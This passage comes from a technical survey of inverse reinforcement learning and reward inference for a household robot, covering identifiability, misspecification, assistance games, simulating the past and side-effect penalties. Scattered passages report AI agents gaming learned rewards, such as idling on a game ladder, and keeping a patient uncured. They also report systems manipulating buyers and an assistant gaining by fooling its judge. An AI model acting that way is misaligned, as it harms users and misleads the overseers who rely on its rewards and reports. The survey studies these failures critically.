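This is because, when α is 1, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). A small increase in θᵢ raises Q(s, a) in proportion to the amount of feature i expected from action a onwards, and raises V(s) in proportion to the amount expected from state s before the action is known. Each step contributes the difference between these two expectations. Over a whole walk, the expectation after one step cancels against the expectation at the start of the next, apart from differences due to random transitions, which average out. This leaves the total amount of the feature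 that occurred minus the total expected at the start. Discounting gives later steps less weight in both totals.

Take an owner who walks from the kitchen to the bedroom twenty times. The short route has three steps and brushes the vase, and the long route has five steps and avoids it. The owner takes the long route sixteen times. If each step costs 0.5 and brushing the vase costs an unknown amount w, the long route is worth −2.5 and the short one −1.5 − w, so

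P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − w))

When w is 0, the model gives the long route a probability of 27 per cent, so the expected number of brushes with the vase in twenty walks is 14.6. The owner brushed it four times. The algorithm therefore raises w until the expected number is also four, which happens at about 2.39.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

That answer depended on knowing the penalty for a step. If that penalty is an unknown amount k, the twenty walks determine only that w − 2k is about 1.39. They fit an owner with a penalty of 0.5 per step and 2.39 for breaking the vase. They also fit an owner who likes walking (a penalty of −0.69 per step) and doesn't mind if the vase breaks (a penalty of 0).

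Zero rewards have been a problem for IRL from the beginning. If every action earns a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, so a method that assumes optimality can fit any behaviour with a zero reward, as if the person wanted nothing. The noisy models do better because, under a zero reward, they predict that the owner will choose between the routes at random. The owner's sixteen long walks out of twenty are about 47 times more probable under the fitted reward than under a zero reward.

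Other ambiguities survive even in the noisy models. One comes from *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, let Φ be 10 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.9. Entering the hallway now earns 9 points more. Leaving it one step later earns 10 less, which the discount reduces to 9, so the two changes cancel. Along any path, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀), from the starting state, remains. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The robot therefore cannot tell an owner who loves entering the hallway and hates leaving it from one who is indifferent to both.

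Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. If a cup placed on a narrow shelf falls half the time, a reward of 4 for a standing cup and 0 for a fallen one produces the same behaviour as the reverse.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that these two ambiguities are the only ones left under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, given unlimited data and a correct model. Both are harmless in the home where the robot watched the owner, because they don't change how the reward function ranks policies there. The optimality model leaves more ambiguity. It can identify the best policies if the owner takes every optimal action at some point, but it generally cannot rank the rest. A robot that cannot carry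 out the owner's favourite plan then cannot tell which of the others is next best.

The harmless ambiguities become serious when the environment changes. If a wider shelf, from which cups never fall, replaces the narrow one, one of the two reward functions makes the shelf a good place for cups while the other makes it worthless. Skalse and Abate give a starker example with a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands directly right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each of the diagonals, which also averages 1. Moves to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed. On the slippery grid, the two functions lead to the same behaviour. On a dry grid, where every step lands in the intended direction, the first makes the agent go right and the second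 makes it go left.

A different discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose the reward function gains 90 points for entering the hallway and loses 100 for leaving it one step later. With γ at 0.9, the later penalty is discounted to 90 and the two changes cancel. With γ at 0.95, the penalty is discounted only to 95, so the detour through the hallway is worth 5 points less than before, and a robot planning with that γ avoids it even if the owner slightly preferred it. The error grows with the size of the potentials.

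Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the reward functions that explained the old behaviour equally well include pairs at a distance arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and a designer can exclude some of them, for instance by requiring rewards to depend only on the state and the action, so that they can't be shifted between outcomes. But the true reward must also meet this requirement, and it may not if the owner cares whether the cup falls.

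### When the person may be irrational

The methods so far fix the behavioural model in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to learn from the same behaviour both what a person wants and what systematic mistakes they make.

They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) equals their policy. Even if the robot knows exactly what its owner would do in every situation, many pairs are compatible:

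| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about an owner who steps round the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | Wants the vase intact and acts sensibly |
| Anti-rational | −R | Wants the vase broken and always does the worst thing for that aim |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | Wants to step round the vase, and wants every other thing they do |
| Indifferent | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and would act the same whatever the reward |

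Given any reward function, the anti-rational planner −p acts as p would if given the negative of that function. So −p given −R acts just as p does given R. The rational pair (p, R) and the anti-rational pair (−p, −R) assign the same probability to every action, so by Bayes' rule, observing more behavior can't change the odds between them.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable to anyone who only wants to predict, but that preferences are different because a robot acts on them. A robot that serves R protects the vase, while one that serves −R smashes it. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest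 possible shortfall.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. The anti-rational pair is barely more complex than the rational one, since it takes only two extra minus signs. The greedy and indifferent pairs are even more of a problem, because they are among the simplest compatible pairs. Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, a few lines of code can produce either the greedy pair or the indifferent one.

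A realistic account of a person is probably longer. It has to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle questions, such as which choices count as mistakes, whose answers vary between cultures, between individuals and even from day to day for the same individual. The claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. They prove the rest of the argument for any programming language that can briefly express the few operations it uses. Penalising programs that take long to run does not favour the realistic account either.

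Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly that do not come from observation. They reason that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance is enough to exclude the anti-rational pair. The greedy pair is harder to exclude and more tempting in practice. Under it, an owner who drops a glass wanted a broken glass. Ruling it out requires assumptions about which actions are mistakes, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn. They see promise in a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to learn the behavioural model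 from data ran into significant practical difficulties.

Another reply is to look for richer evidence than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which one she has, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But the reader has to be right that a variable named something like "probability of winning" really represents that. With a human brain, somebody would have to work out what the relevant signals mean before using them as evidence.

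The argument also applies to asking Alice what she wants, because speaking is behaviour too. A planner that reverses every choice could also reverse her answers. The fifty answers in the household example are useful only because the robot's designers assume that the owner understands the questions and mostly answers them truthfully. This assumption is much weaker than a complete theory of human error, so there is good reason to collect answers even when plenty of other behaviour is available.

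Knowing the right pair would still leave a problem, because an adviser that serves R could raise it by taking decisions away from a client who acts imperfectly, or by changing how the client behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the purchases that people really like the products, even though behaviour is poor evidence about values when the observer has helped produce it.

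### How far a person may depart from the model

In practice, designers pick a behavioural model and accept that it is wrong, so they need to know how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a given departure if an algorithm that assumes the model still learns a reward function equivalent to the true one when people depart from the model in that way.

A model that assumes people act optimally tolerates no departure from that assumption. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wide range of errors if the aim is only to find the best policies, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value of β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong value of α.

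An owner may want the plant watered every evening but often forget to do it. If the owner waters it on 60 per cent of evenings, the Boltzmann-rational model with β at 1 infers that watering is better than not watering by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The model correctly infers that the owner prefers watering, but the size of the preference reflects the owner's memory more than how much the owner loves the plant. A robot that deducts 0.5 points for each step would not walk one extra step to save it. If the owner remembers on only 40 per cent of evenings, the model wrongly infers that the owner prefers the plant dry, and more evenings of data strengthen this conclusion.

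Neither noisy model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. All three standard models use a constant discount factor γ, which is known to match people's discounting poorly. For example, someone may prefer one chocolate today to two tomorrow, but two in thirty-one days to one in thirty. No single value of γ produces both choices. Behavioural scientists often describe such people with *hyperbolic* discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then slowly.

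Skalse and Abate prove in their later paper that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ or in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the learned reward. On their scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, where the two are almost unrelated.

They also show that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. With β at 1, an owner who prefers the long route by 0.02 points takes it 50.5 per cent of the time, and an owner with the opposite preference takes it 49.5 per cent of the time, so an error of one percentage point can make one look like the other. Neither owner cares much which route they take, but rescaling the learned reward, or requiring it to be large, does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make all the reward values large while the part that affects decisions stays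 tiny.

Proofs about the worst case do not show how often it occurs. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model produced large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. These results support developing better models of people, even though no model will be exact.

### Means mistaken for ends

People do many things only for their consequences. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables for the first person and look for healthier ice cream for the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small confusion between means and ends can lead to the worst possible result.

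Their example has three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1, and the *terminal goal* has a large reward M. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal, which always returns it to the common state. In a household version, a robot would wait for rare dinner guests, heat the oven at some expense, serve a splendid meal and then wait again.

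The agent should maximise its average reward per step. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, moving on at every opportunity earns

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.99 / 1.02 ≈ 0.97

The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, averaging −1. In the household version, this means keeping the oven hot forever without anyone eating.

Now let the learned reward mix the true reward r with the value V*, which measures how much future reward a state promises:

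r̂ = (1 − m)r + mV*

Adding a constant to r̂ or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour maximises it. In the example, a hot oven is worth about 97 points more than the common state, because a meal is one step away. If m is 0.05, the learned reward is 0 for the common state, about 3.9 for the instrumental goal and about 100 for the terminal goal. But meals are rare, so moving on at every opportunity earns an average learned reward of about 1.02, while staying with the hot oven earns 3.9. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays with the hot oven and gets an average true reward of −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, this happens whenever M is large enough and ε small enough.

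They also show that the mixing can come from a common way of learning a reward function, which is to show people pairs of short clips and ask which is better. The standard algorithm treats each answer as a comparison of the total reward inside each clip. But a person may also consider where a clip ends, and prefer the one that finishes with a hot oven because dinner will follow. If the clips are single steps from the same starting state, they differ only in the value of their final states, meaning the reward that can still follow. The algorithm doesn't represent this value separately and counts it as reward, so with unlimited data the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, this leads to the worst policy when M exceeds about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

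Potential shaping can reward progress safely because it subtracts the reward for reaching a state when the agent leaves that state. A robot that stays by the hot oven therefore gets no extra reward, whereas with a learned reward that contains V*, it is rewarded again at every step.

Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, another game in the experiment, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. The learned reward function rewarded this, but the game gave no points for it. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical therapy program for obsessive hand-washing. The program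 might learn to reward short periods of abstention, an early stage of treatment, and keep a patient at that stage because a cured patient would leave.

The theorem covers only the three-state example and a strict definition of mixing. Marklund and colleagues also expect problems wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and a promising but low-reward state is easy to stay in, and both kinds of state are common in housework.

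### Learning across tasks and people

Watching the owner in a second task can remove some of the ambiguity. The robot could not tell from the twenty walks to the bedroom whether the owner dislikes brushing the vase or likes walking. If the owner also chooses between a three-step and a five-step route to the garden, with no vase on either, the robot can estimate the penalty for each step separately. If the owner takes the longer garden route 27 per cent of the time, the penalty is 0.5 per step, which puts the penalty for brushing the vase at 2.39. If the owner takes it 80 per cent of the time, they like walking, and this explains the walks to the bedroom without a dislike of brushing the vase.

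*Repeated* IRL extends this to a series of tasks in which the person's reward function stays the same while the environment changes. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that optimal behaviour across a full enough range of environments determines the reward function except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what is best. Haoyang Cao and colleagues found in 2021 that several environments also reduce the ambiguity under maximum causal entropy. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, more tasks do not help against an unknown kind of irrationality, because the anti-rational owner who wants the opposite would act the same way in every task.

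Several people in one home raise a different difficulty, since they may agree about what tidiness is and disagree about how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two questions. They replace the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each value, and call the rule that computes them the *grounding* of the values. A person's *value system* is then a set of weights:

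R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

Leaving the toys out might score −4 for tidiness and 3 for children's play. A parent who weights these values at 0.3 and 0.7 gives it a total of 0.9 and leaves the toys out, while a grandparent with the weights reversed gives it −1.9 and puts them away. The robot can learn the grounding from comparisons between courses of action, and each person's weights from what that person does. It can also explain its choices in terms of named values, which a single learned reward does not allow.

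Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated firefighter and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The grounding was especially hard to learn in the firefighter task, while the weights were harder to learn in the road network because the values were correlated. If the quickest route is nearly always also the cheapest, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices which of the two matters to them. The researchers supplied the list of relevant values in both tasks, so the method learns what a value such as "tidiness" means and how much it counts, but does not learn which values belong on the list.

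### Assistance games

In ordinary IRL, the robot watches the person act. An *assistance game* puts them in the same environment, where both act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give the formal definition. At the start, chance picks an initial state s₁ and the *reward parameters* θ, which describe the person's goal. At each step the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant an action aᴿ. The person can base the choice on θ, while the assistant can use only the history of states and actions. Both want to maximise

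J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The assistant therefore has reason to learn about θ whenever doing so would improve its later actions. It may ask, wait, or try something that is easy to undo. The person can also act in a way that shows what they want. The assistant gets no reward for fooling the person, because the reward depends on θ and not on the person's approval.

These advantages depend on a model of how people act given θ, which IRL also needs. With that model fixed, the game becomes a problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. Such problems are hard to solve, and earlier experiments had mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a problem with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person constructs a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Placing or removing a block correctly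 earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

A standard RL algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could teach it to get in the person's way to place the blocks itself. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choosing actions. One part of a neural network predicts the blueprint from what has happened so far, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and picks a promising one.

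The researchers also compared models of the person, using recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. The results show how badly a rational model can describe real behaviour. After three minutes, the human players had completed 25 per cent of the house, while a simulated player trained only to maximise reward had completed 79 per cent. The simulated player also predicted people's individual actions very poorly. A model that imitated the recordings predicted those actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it completed only 9 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 26 per cent and predicted actions almost as well, so the researchers used it to train their final assistant.

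They then tested the assistant with the same simulated player on 1,000 houses, alongside one assistant trained to predict what a builder would do next and another trained to imitate a human expert's help:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
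| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When the assistant had built a wall too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. One correction was enough because the assistant had learned how houses are usually built.

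A robot with fifty answers would need this kind of result, which required very little human data. But the researchers supplied a lot of other information. They used the blueprint to score every action during training, and the assistant learned from the training houses which blueprints were likely. They also defined help as one point per correct block, so the assistant had to work out which house the player wanted but not whether the player would rather build it alone.

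Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would gain little by merely convincing the simulated user that the work was done. It could still gain by convincing the judge, whose verdict is a proxy for what a real user would have wanted.

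## Inferring values from the state people have left the world in

A robot that learns from behaviour has to be present when people act, and a robot new to a flat has not yet watched anyone. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argued that people have already arranged the place where they live largely as they want it, so a robot can learn about their wishes from the first state it observes.

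This evidence is most useful for finding out what to leave alone. Owners tell a robot what to do, but they rarely list everything it should not do, because they don't think of preferences that the home already satisfies. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Most people would take care not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before, because someone must have stacked the cards and would not have gone to that much trouble without caring about the result.

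### How much an intact vase proves

Suppose a vase stands in a hallway. An indifferent person breaks it half the times they walk through, and a careful person breaks it 5 per cent of the time. After one person has walked through, the vase has a 0.95 chance of being intact if that person is careful and a 0.5 chance if they are indifferent. An intact vase therefore favours "careful" by 1.9 to 1. If it is still intact after five independent walks through, the ratio is 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1. A robot that began with a probability of 0.7 that the owner cares about the vase would now put it at 0.98.

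A vase that nobody would have passed gives no evidence, because it would be intact whether or not people cared about it. In this example, a broken vase is weaker evidence than an intact one. After people have passed it five times, the chance that the vase is broken is 97 per cent if they are indifferent and 23 per cent if they are careful, so a broken vase favours "indifferent" by only about 4 to 1.

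The robot did not see any of these passages, so it has to estimate how many there were. If it assigns equal probability to zero and five passages, the probability of an intact vase is 0.89 for careful people and 0.52 for indifferent ones, and the ratio falls from 25 to 1.7. The robot can also be wrong about the vase. A steel vase would survive all five passages whether or not people were careful. What the robot can learn from a room therefore depends heavily on what it already knows about how rooms change.

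### Summing over possible pasts

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that the owner acted for T steps before the robot arrived and left the world in the state s₀. As in the IRL methods of the previous section, the reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights θ, and the owner follows the maximum causal entropy model. The probability of the observed state is a sum over every past that could have led to it:

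p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

Each term multiplies the probabilities of the owner's actions, which depend on θ, by the transition probabilities, which do not. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, and to do so it climbs the slope

slope of ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | s₀, θ) × slope of ln p(past, s₀ | θ)

The first factor is the probability of a particular past, given the state the robot found and the current guess about θ. The second is the slope that IRL would use if the robot had watched that past happen. RLSP therefore runs IRL on all possible pasts at once, weighting each by its probability.

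For example, suppose the owner walked down the hallway once, and either stepped round the vase, which is safe, or brushed past it, which breaks it half the time. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on broken vases, so it considers both choices equally likely. Before the choice, the expected number of breakages is 0.25. Stepping round the vase lowers this to 0, which gives a slope of −0.25, and brushing past it raises it to 0.5, which gives a slope of +0.25. Since the vase is intact, the probability that the owner stepped round it is 2/3, and the probability that they brushed past it and were lucky is 1/3. The overall slope is

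2/3 × (−0.25) + 1/3 × 0.25 ≈ −0.083

It is negative, so the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases and then recalculates the probabilities of the two pasts.

In this example, a stronger dislike of broken vases always makes the intact vase more probable, so the algorithm would keep lowering the weight on broken vases indefinitely. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a prior that favours weights near zero. The robot can infer from the intact vase that the owner probably dislikes broken ones, but its estimate of how strongly depends largely on the prior.

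Five possible actions over 20 steps give about 95 trillion action sequences, far too many to list. RLSP instead uses dynamic programming, which moves forward one step at a time and merges all the histories that reach the same state. This works only if the states are few enough to enumerate.

The inferred reward is usually highest in the state the robot found, so a robot that followed it alone would tend to do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward that the owner specified:

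θ_final = θ_inferred + λθ_specified

The two parts will often conflict, because the owner gives an instruction in order to change something. λ sets how much of the existing arrangement the robot may disturb to carry out the instruction. The researchers also tried using the specified reward as the centre of the prior, which worked about equally well. They suggest two improvements. One is to separate what the owner was trying to do from what the owner was careful not to disturb, and keep only the latter. The other is for the robot to ask the owner about conflicts.

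### Penalties for side effects

Before RLSP, researchers had mostly tried to prevent unwanted side effects without learning what people want. The simplest method is to penalise any change in the features f of the state:

R(s) = R_specified(s) − λ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖

A more selective penalty is *relative reachability*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of a state y from a state x as

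reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. When γ is 1, this is the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. The robot incurs a penalty when states become harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Moving a chair costs nothing when γ is 1, because the robot can move it back. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

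*Attainable utility preservation*, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), looks at what the robot could still achieve instead of where it could still go. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the method, describes how it works. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, and a baseline action a₀, such as standing still. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the robot could get under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. With positive rewards, one version of the penalised reward is

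R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

Suppose one auxiliary reward is for dusting the vase and another is for vacuuming the hallway. If the robot stands still, it could later earn 4 from dusting and 6 from vacuuming. If it knocks the vase over, it could earn 0 from dusting and 7 from vacuuming, because there is more to pick up. The changes of 4 and 1 add up to 5, so the penalty is 5/10, or 0.5, when λ is 1. Counting gains as well as losses gives the robot less reason to manipulate or protect particular abilities.

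Both penalties are hard to compute in a realistic home. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a complex environment for testing side effects, concluded that the penalties needed further research before they could be applied to large environments that change by themselves. Neither penalty depends on what the owner wants, and more computing power would not change that. Frying an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a penalty large enough to protect the vase may also prevent cooking.

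### Tests in small grid worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with these penalties in small grid worlds. The specified reward left out something the owner cared about in every one except the easier version of the battery task. The table shows which methods produced the behavior the owner wanted when RLSP was given the owner's starting state.

| Test | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
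|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train running on a track | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to collect | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, train included in the reward | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Batteries, train left out of the reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from the owner's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

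In the train test, the robot had to reach a door without stepping on a moving toy train. Under the deviation penalty, the robot broke the train immediately, because this kept the train in one place and stopped it from changing the features further. RLSP gave no weight to the train's location, since no preference about location helped explain the state.

In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. The basket had been empty when the owner started and now contained two apples. RLSP inferred that the owner wanted apples in the basket, so the robot picked more. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, since a penalty gives a robot no reason to start a task. But Shah and colleagues are not sure it is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one its owner set.

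In the battery test, the train stopped after ten steps unless it got a new battery, and the owner had already used one of the two batteries on it. Under the penalties, using the second battery counted as damage. RLSP inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, and put the second battery in. It also inferred that the owner disliked having batteries, because this explains a missing battery almost as well. The mistake did no harm in the test because the batteries had no use except to power the train. In a real home, a robot with this reward might throw the spare batteries away.

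RLSP failed when the vase stood far from the owner's route. No sensible path to the owner's goal went near it, so the unbroken vase was not evidence that the owner cared about it, and the robot walked through it on the way to its own goal. When the researchers instead set RLSP to allow for the owner having started anywhere, its inference included pasts in which the owner would have had to avoid the vase, and the robot avoided it too. That was the right behaviour, but it was based on pasts that had not happened. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later described this test as one where an algorithm should not learn anything significant about vases. If this is right, the robot needs another source of information here, such as a side-effect penalty or a question to the owner.

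Not knowing the starting state had smaller effects elsewhere. RLSP inferred a weaker dislike of broken vases, because in many of the additional possible pasts the owner never had a chance to break one. It also stopped inferring that the owner liked carpets. It had made that mistake with a known starting state because most of the few possible paths crossed a carpet.

RLSP also needs an assumed horizon, the number of steps for which the owner has been acting. If the horizon is only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain them, and the robot learns little. If it is too long, the effect depends on the kind of preference. The robot still learns what not to do, but with too much confidence, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. With the numbers used earlier, an intact vase favours "careful" by 3.6 to 1 after two passages, but a robot that assumes ten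 would calculate 613 to 1. For tasks, the inference becomes weaker. An owner who has collected two apples in a hundred steps doesn't seem to want apples much. In the battery test, an assumed horizon of a hundred steps implied that the owner had waited until the 98th to replace the battery, which hardly any reward function explains. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone.

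The researchers gave RLSP a lot of help in these worlds. They supplied the exact transition probabilities and wrote the features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases. RLSP only had to infer whether the owner minded broken vases and how much, without first having to identify them as relevant.

### Simulating the past with neural networks

Deep RLSP, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, replaces the handwritten features and the list of all states with neural networks. It needs a simulator of the environment and a set of recorded interactions, which can come from random actions. From these it learns several things:

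- A *feature encoder* turns each state into a list of numbers, the features, from which a second network can reconstruct the state.
- An *inverse dynamics model* takes a state and the action that led to it, and predicts the state before.
- A *policy* maximises the current guess at the reward, with some randomness.
- An *inverse policy* takes a state and predicts which action someone following that policy had just taken.

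The encoder has to learn its features separately because one observed state contains too little information to determine them. A network free to learn any reward function from s₀ could assign a reward of 1 to that exact state and 0 to all others.

To improve its guess, the algorithm first simulates backwards from s₀. It alternates between the inverse policy and the inverse dynamics model until it reaches a possible earlier state. It then simulates forwards from that earlier state with the current policy. The slope is the difference between the two:

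slope ≈ average feature total going backwards − average feature total going forwards

Suppose the robot finds an intact vase but currently believes the owner wants it broken. Every simulated past has to end in s₀, where the vase is intact. The forward simulations do not, so the policy breaks the vase in them. This difference lowers the estimated reward for a broken vase. Once the two sets of simulations match, the slope is zero and learning stops.

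Errors in the inverse models accumulate at each step into the past, so Lindner and colleagues started with pasts one step long and increased the length to at most ten. The results were worse with up to 30 steps. They also stopped using information about where the past began. In their example, someone who sees Alice leave San Francisco airport should imagine a different flight depending on whether she started in Tokyo or New York. Deep RLSP's inverse models do not make this distinction.

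With the handwritten features, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had in all the grid worlds. Lindner and colleagues then tested it on simulated robots with continuous movements: a pole to balance, a two-legged runner called Cheetah and a one-legged Hopper. They trained a policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour, and gave the algorithm only those states. To evaluate the inferred reward, they trained a new policy on it and scored that policy with the true reward. The table gives the scores for a single state, averaged over three runs, with standard errors in brackets.

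| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Averaging features | Imitation (GAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
| Hopper, episode ends after a fall | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, penalty for a fall | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

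GAIL, a standard imitation method, also received the action and the next state. The averaging method assumes that the observed states are good and rewards the robot for staying close to their average features, without simulating the past. It outscored Deep RLSP on every task except the pole when given one state, and in nine of the fifteen combinations of task and number of states overall. Many of these differences are smaller than the errors. A clear exception is running backwards, where averaging scored close to a policy trained on the true reward and Deep RLSP scored about half as much.

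Averaging works well here because each state records the speed of the joints as well as their position. A snapshot of a Cheetah running backwards includes its backward motion, so a robot that keeps its state similar to the snapshot has to run backwards. The state of a home often doesn't capture the desired behavior in this way. In the battery test, the robot using averaging inferred that it should not use up the remaining battery. Simulating the past is worth the effort when the observed state results from what the owner wanted but is not itself something to preserve.

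The pole result is also less reliable than its average suggests. A mean of 303 with an error of 299 is consistent with one of three runs nearly succeeding and the other two failing. The pole falls almost at once in random recordings, so the researchers had to add recordings from an expert policy before the models could learn what a balanced pole looks like.

One experiment used skills that nobody had written a reward for. An unsupervised exploration algorithm had trained a Cheetah to move forward slowly while balancing on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned to do roughly the same from a single state, though its Cheetah sometimes drops back to its feet or falls over. The averaging method produced nothing similar. For a second skill, jumping, Deep RLSP learned erratic hops from one state and a fairly close copy from 50. Lindner and colleagues judged the similarity by watching videos, because their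 attempt to measure it was inconclusive.

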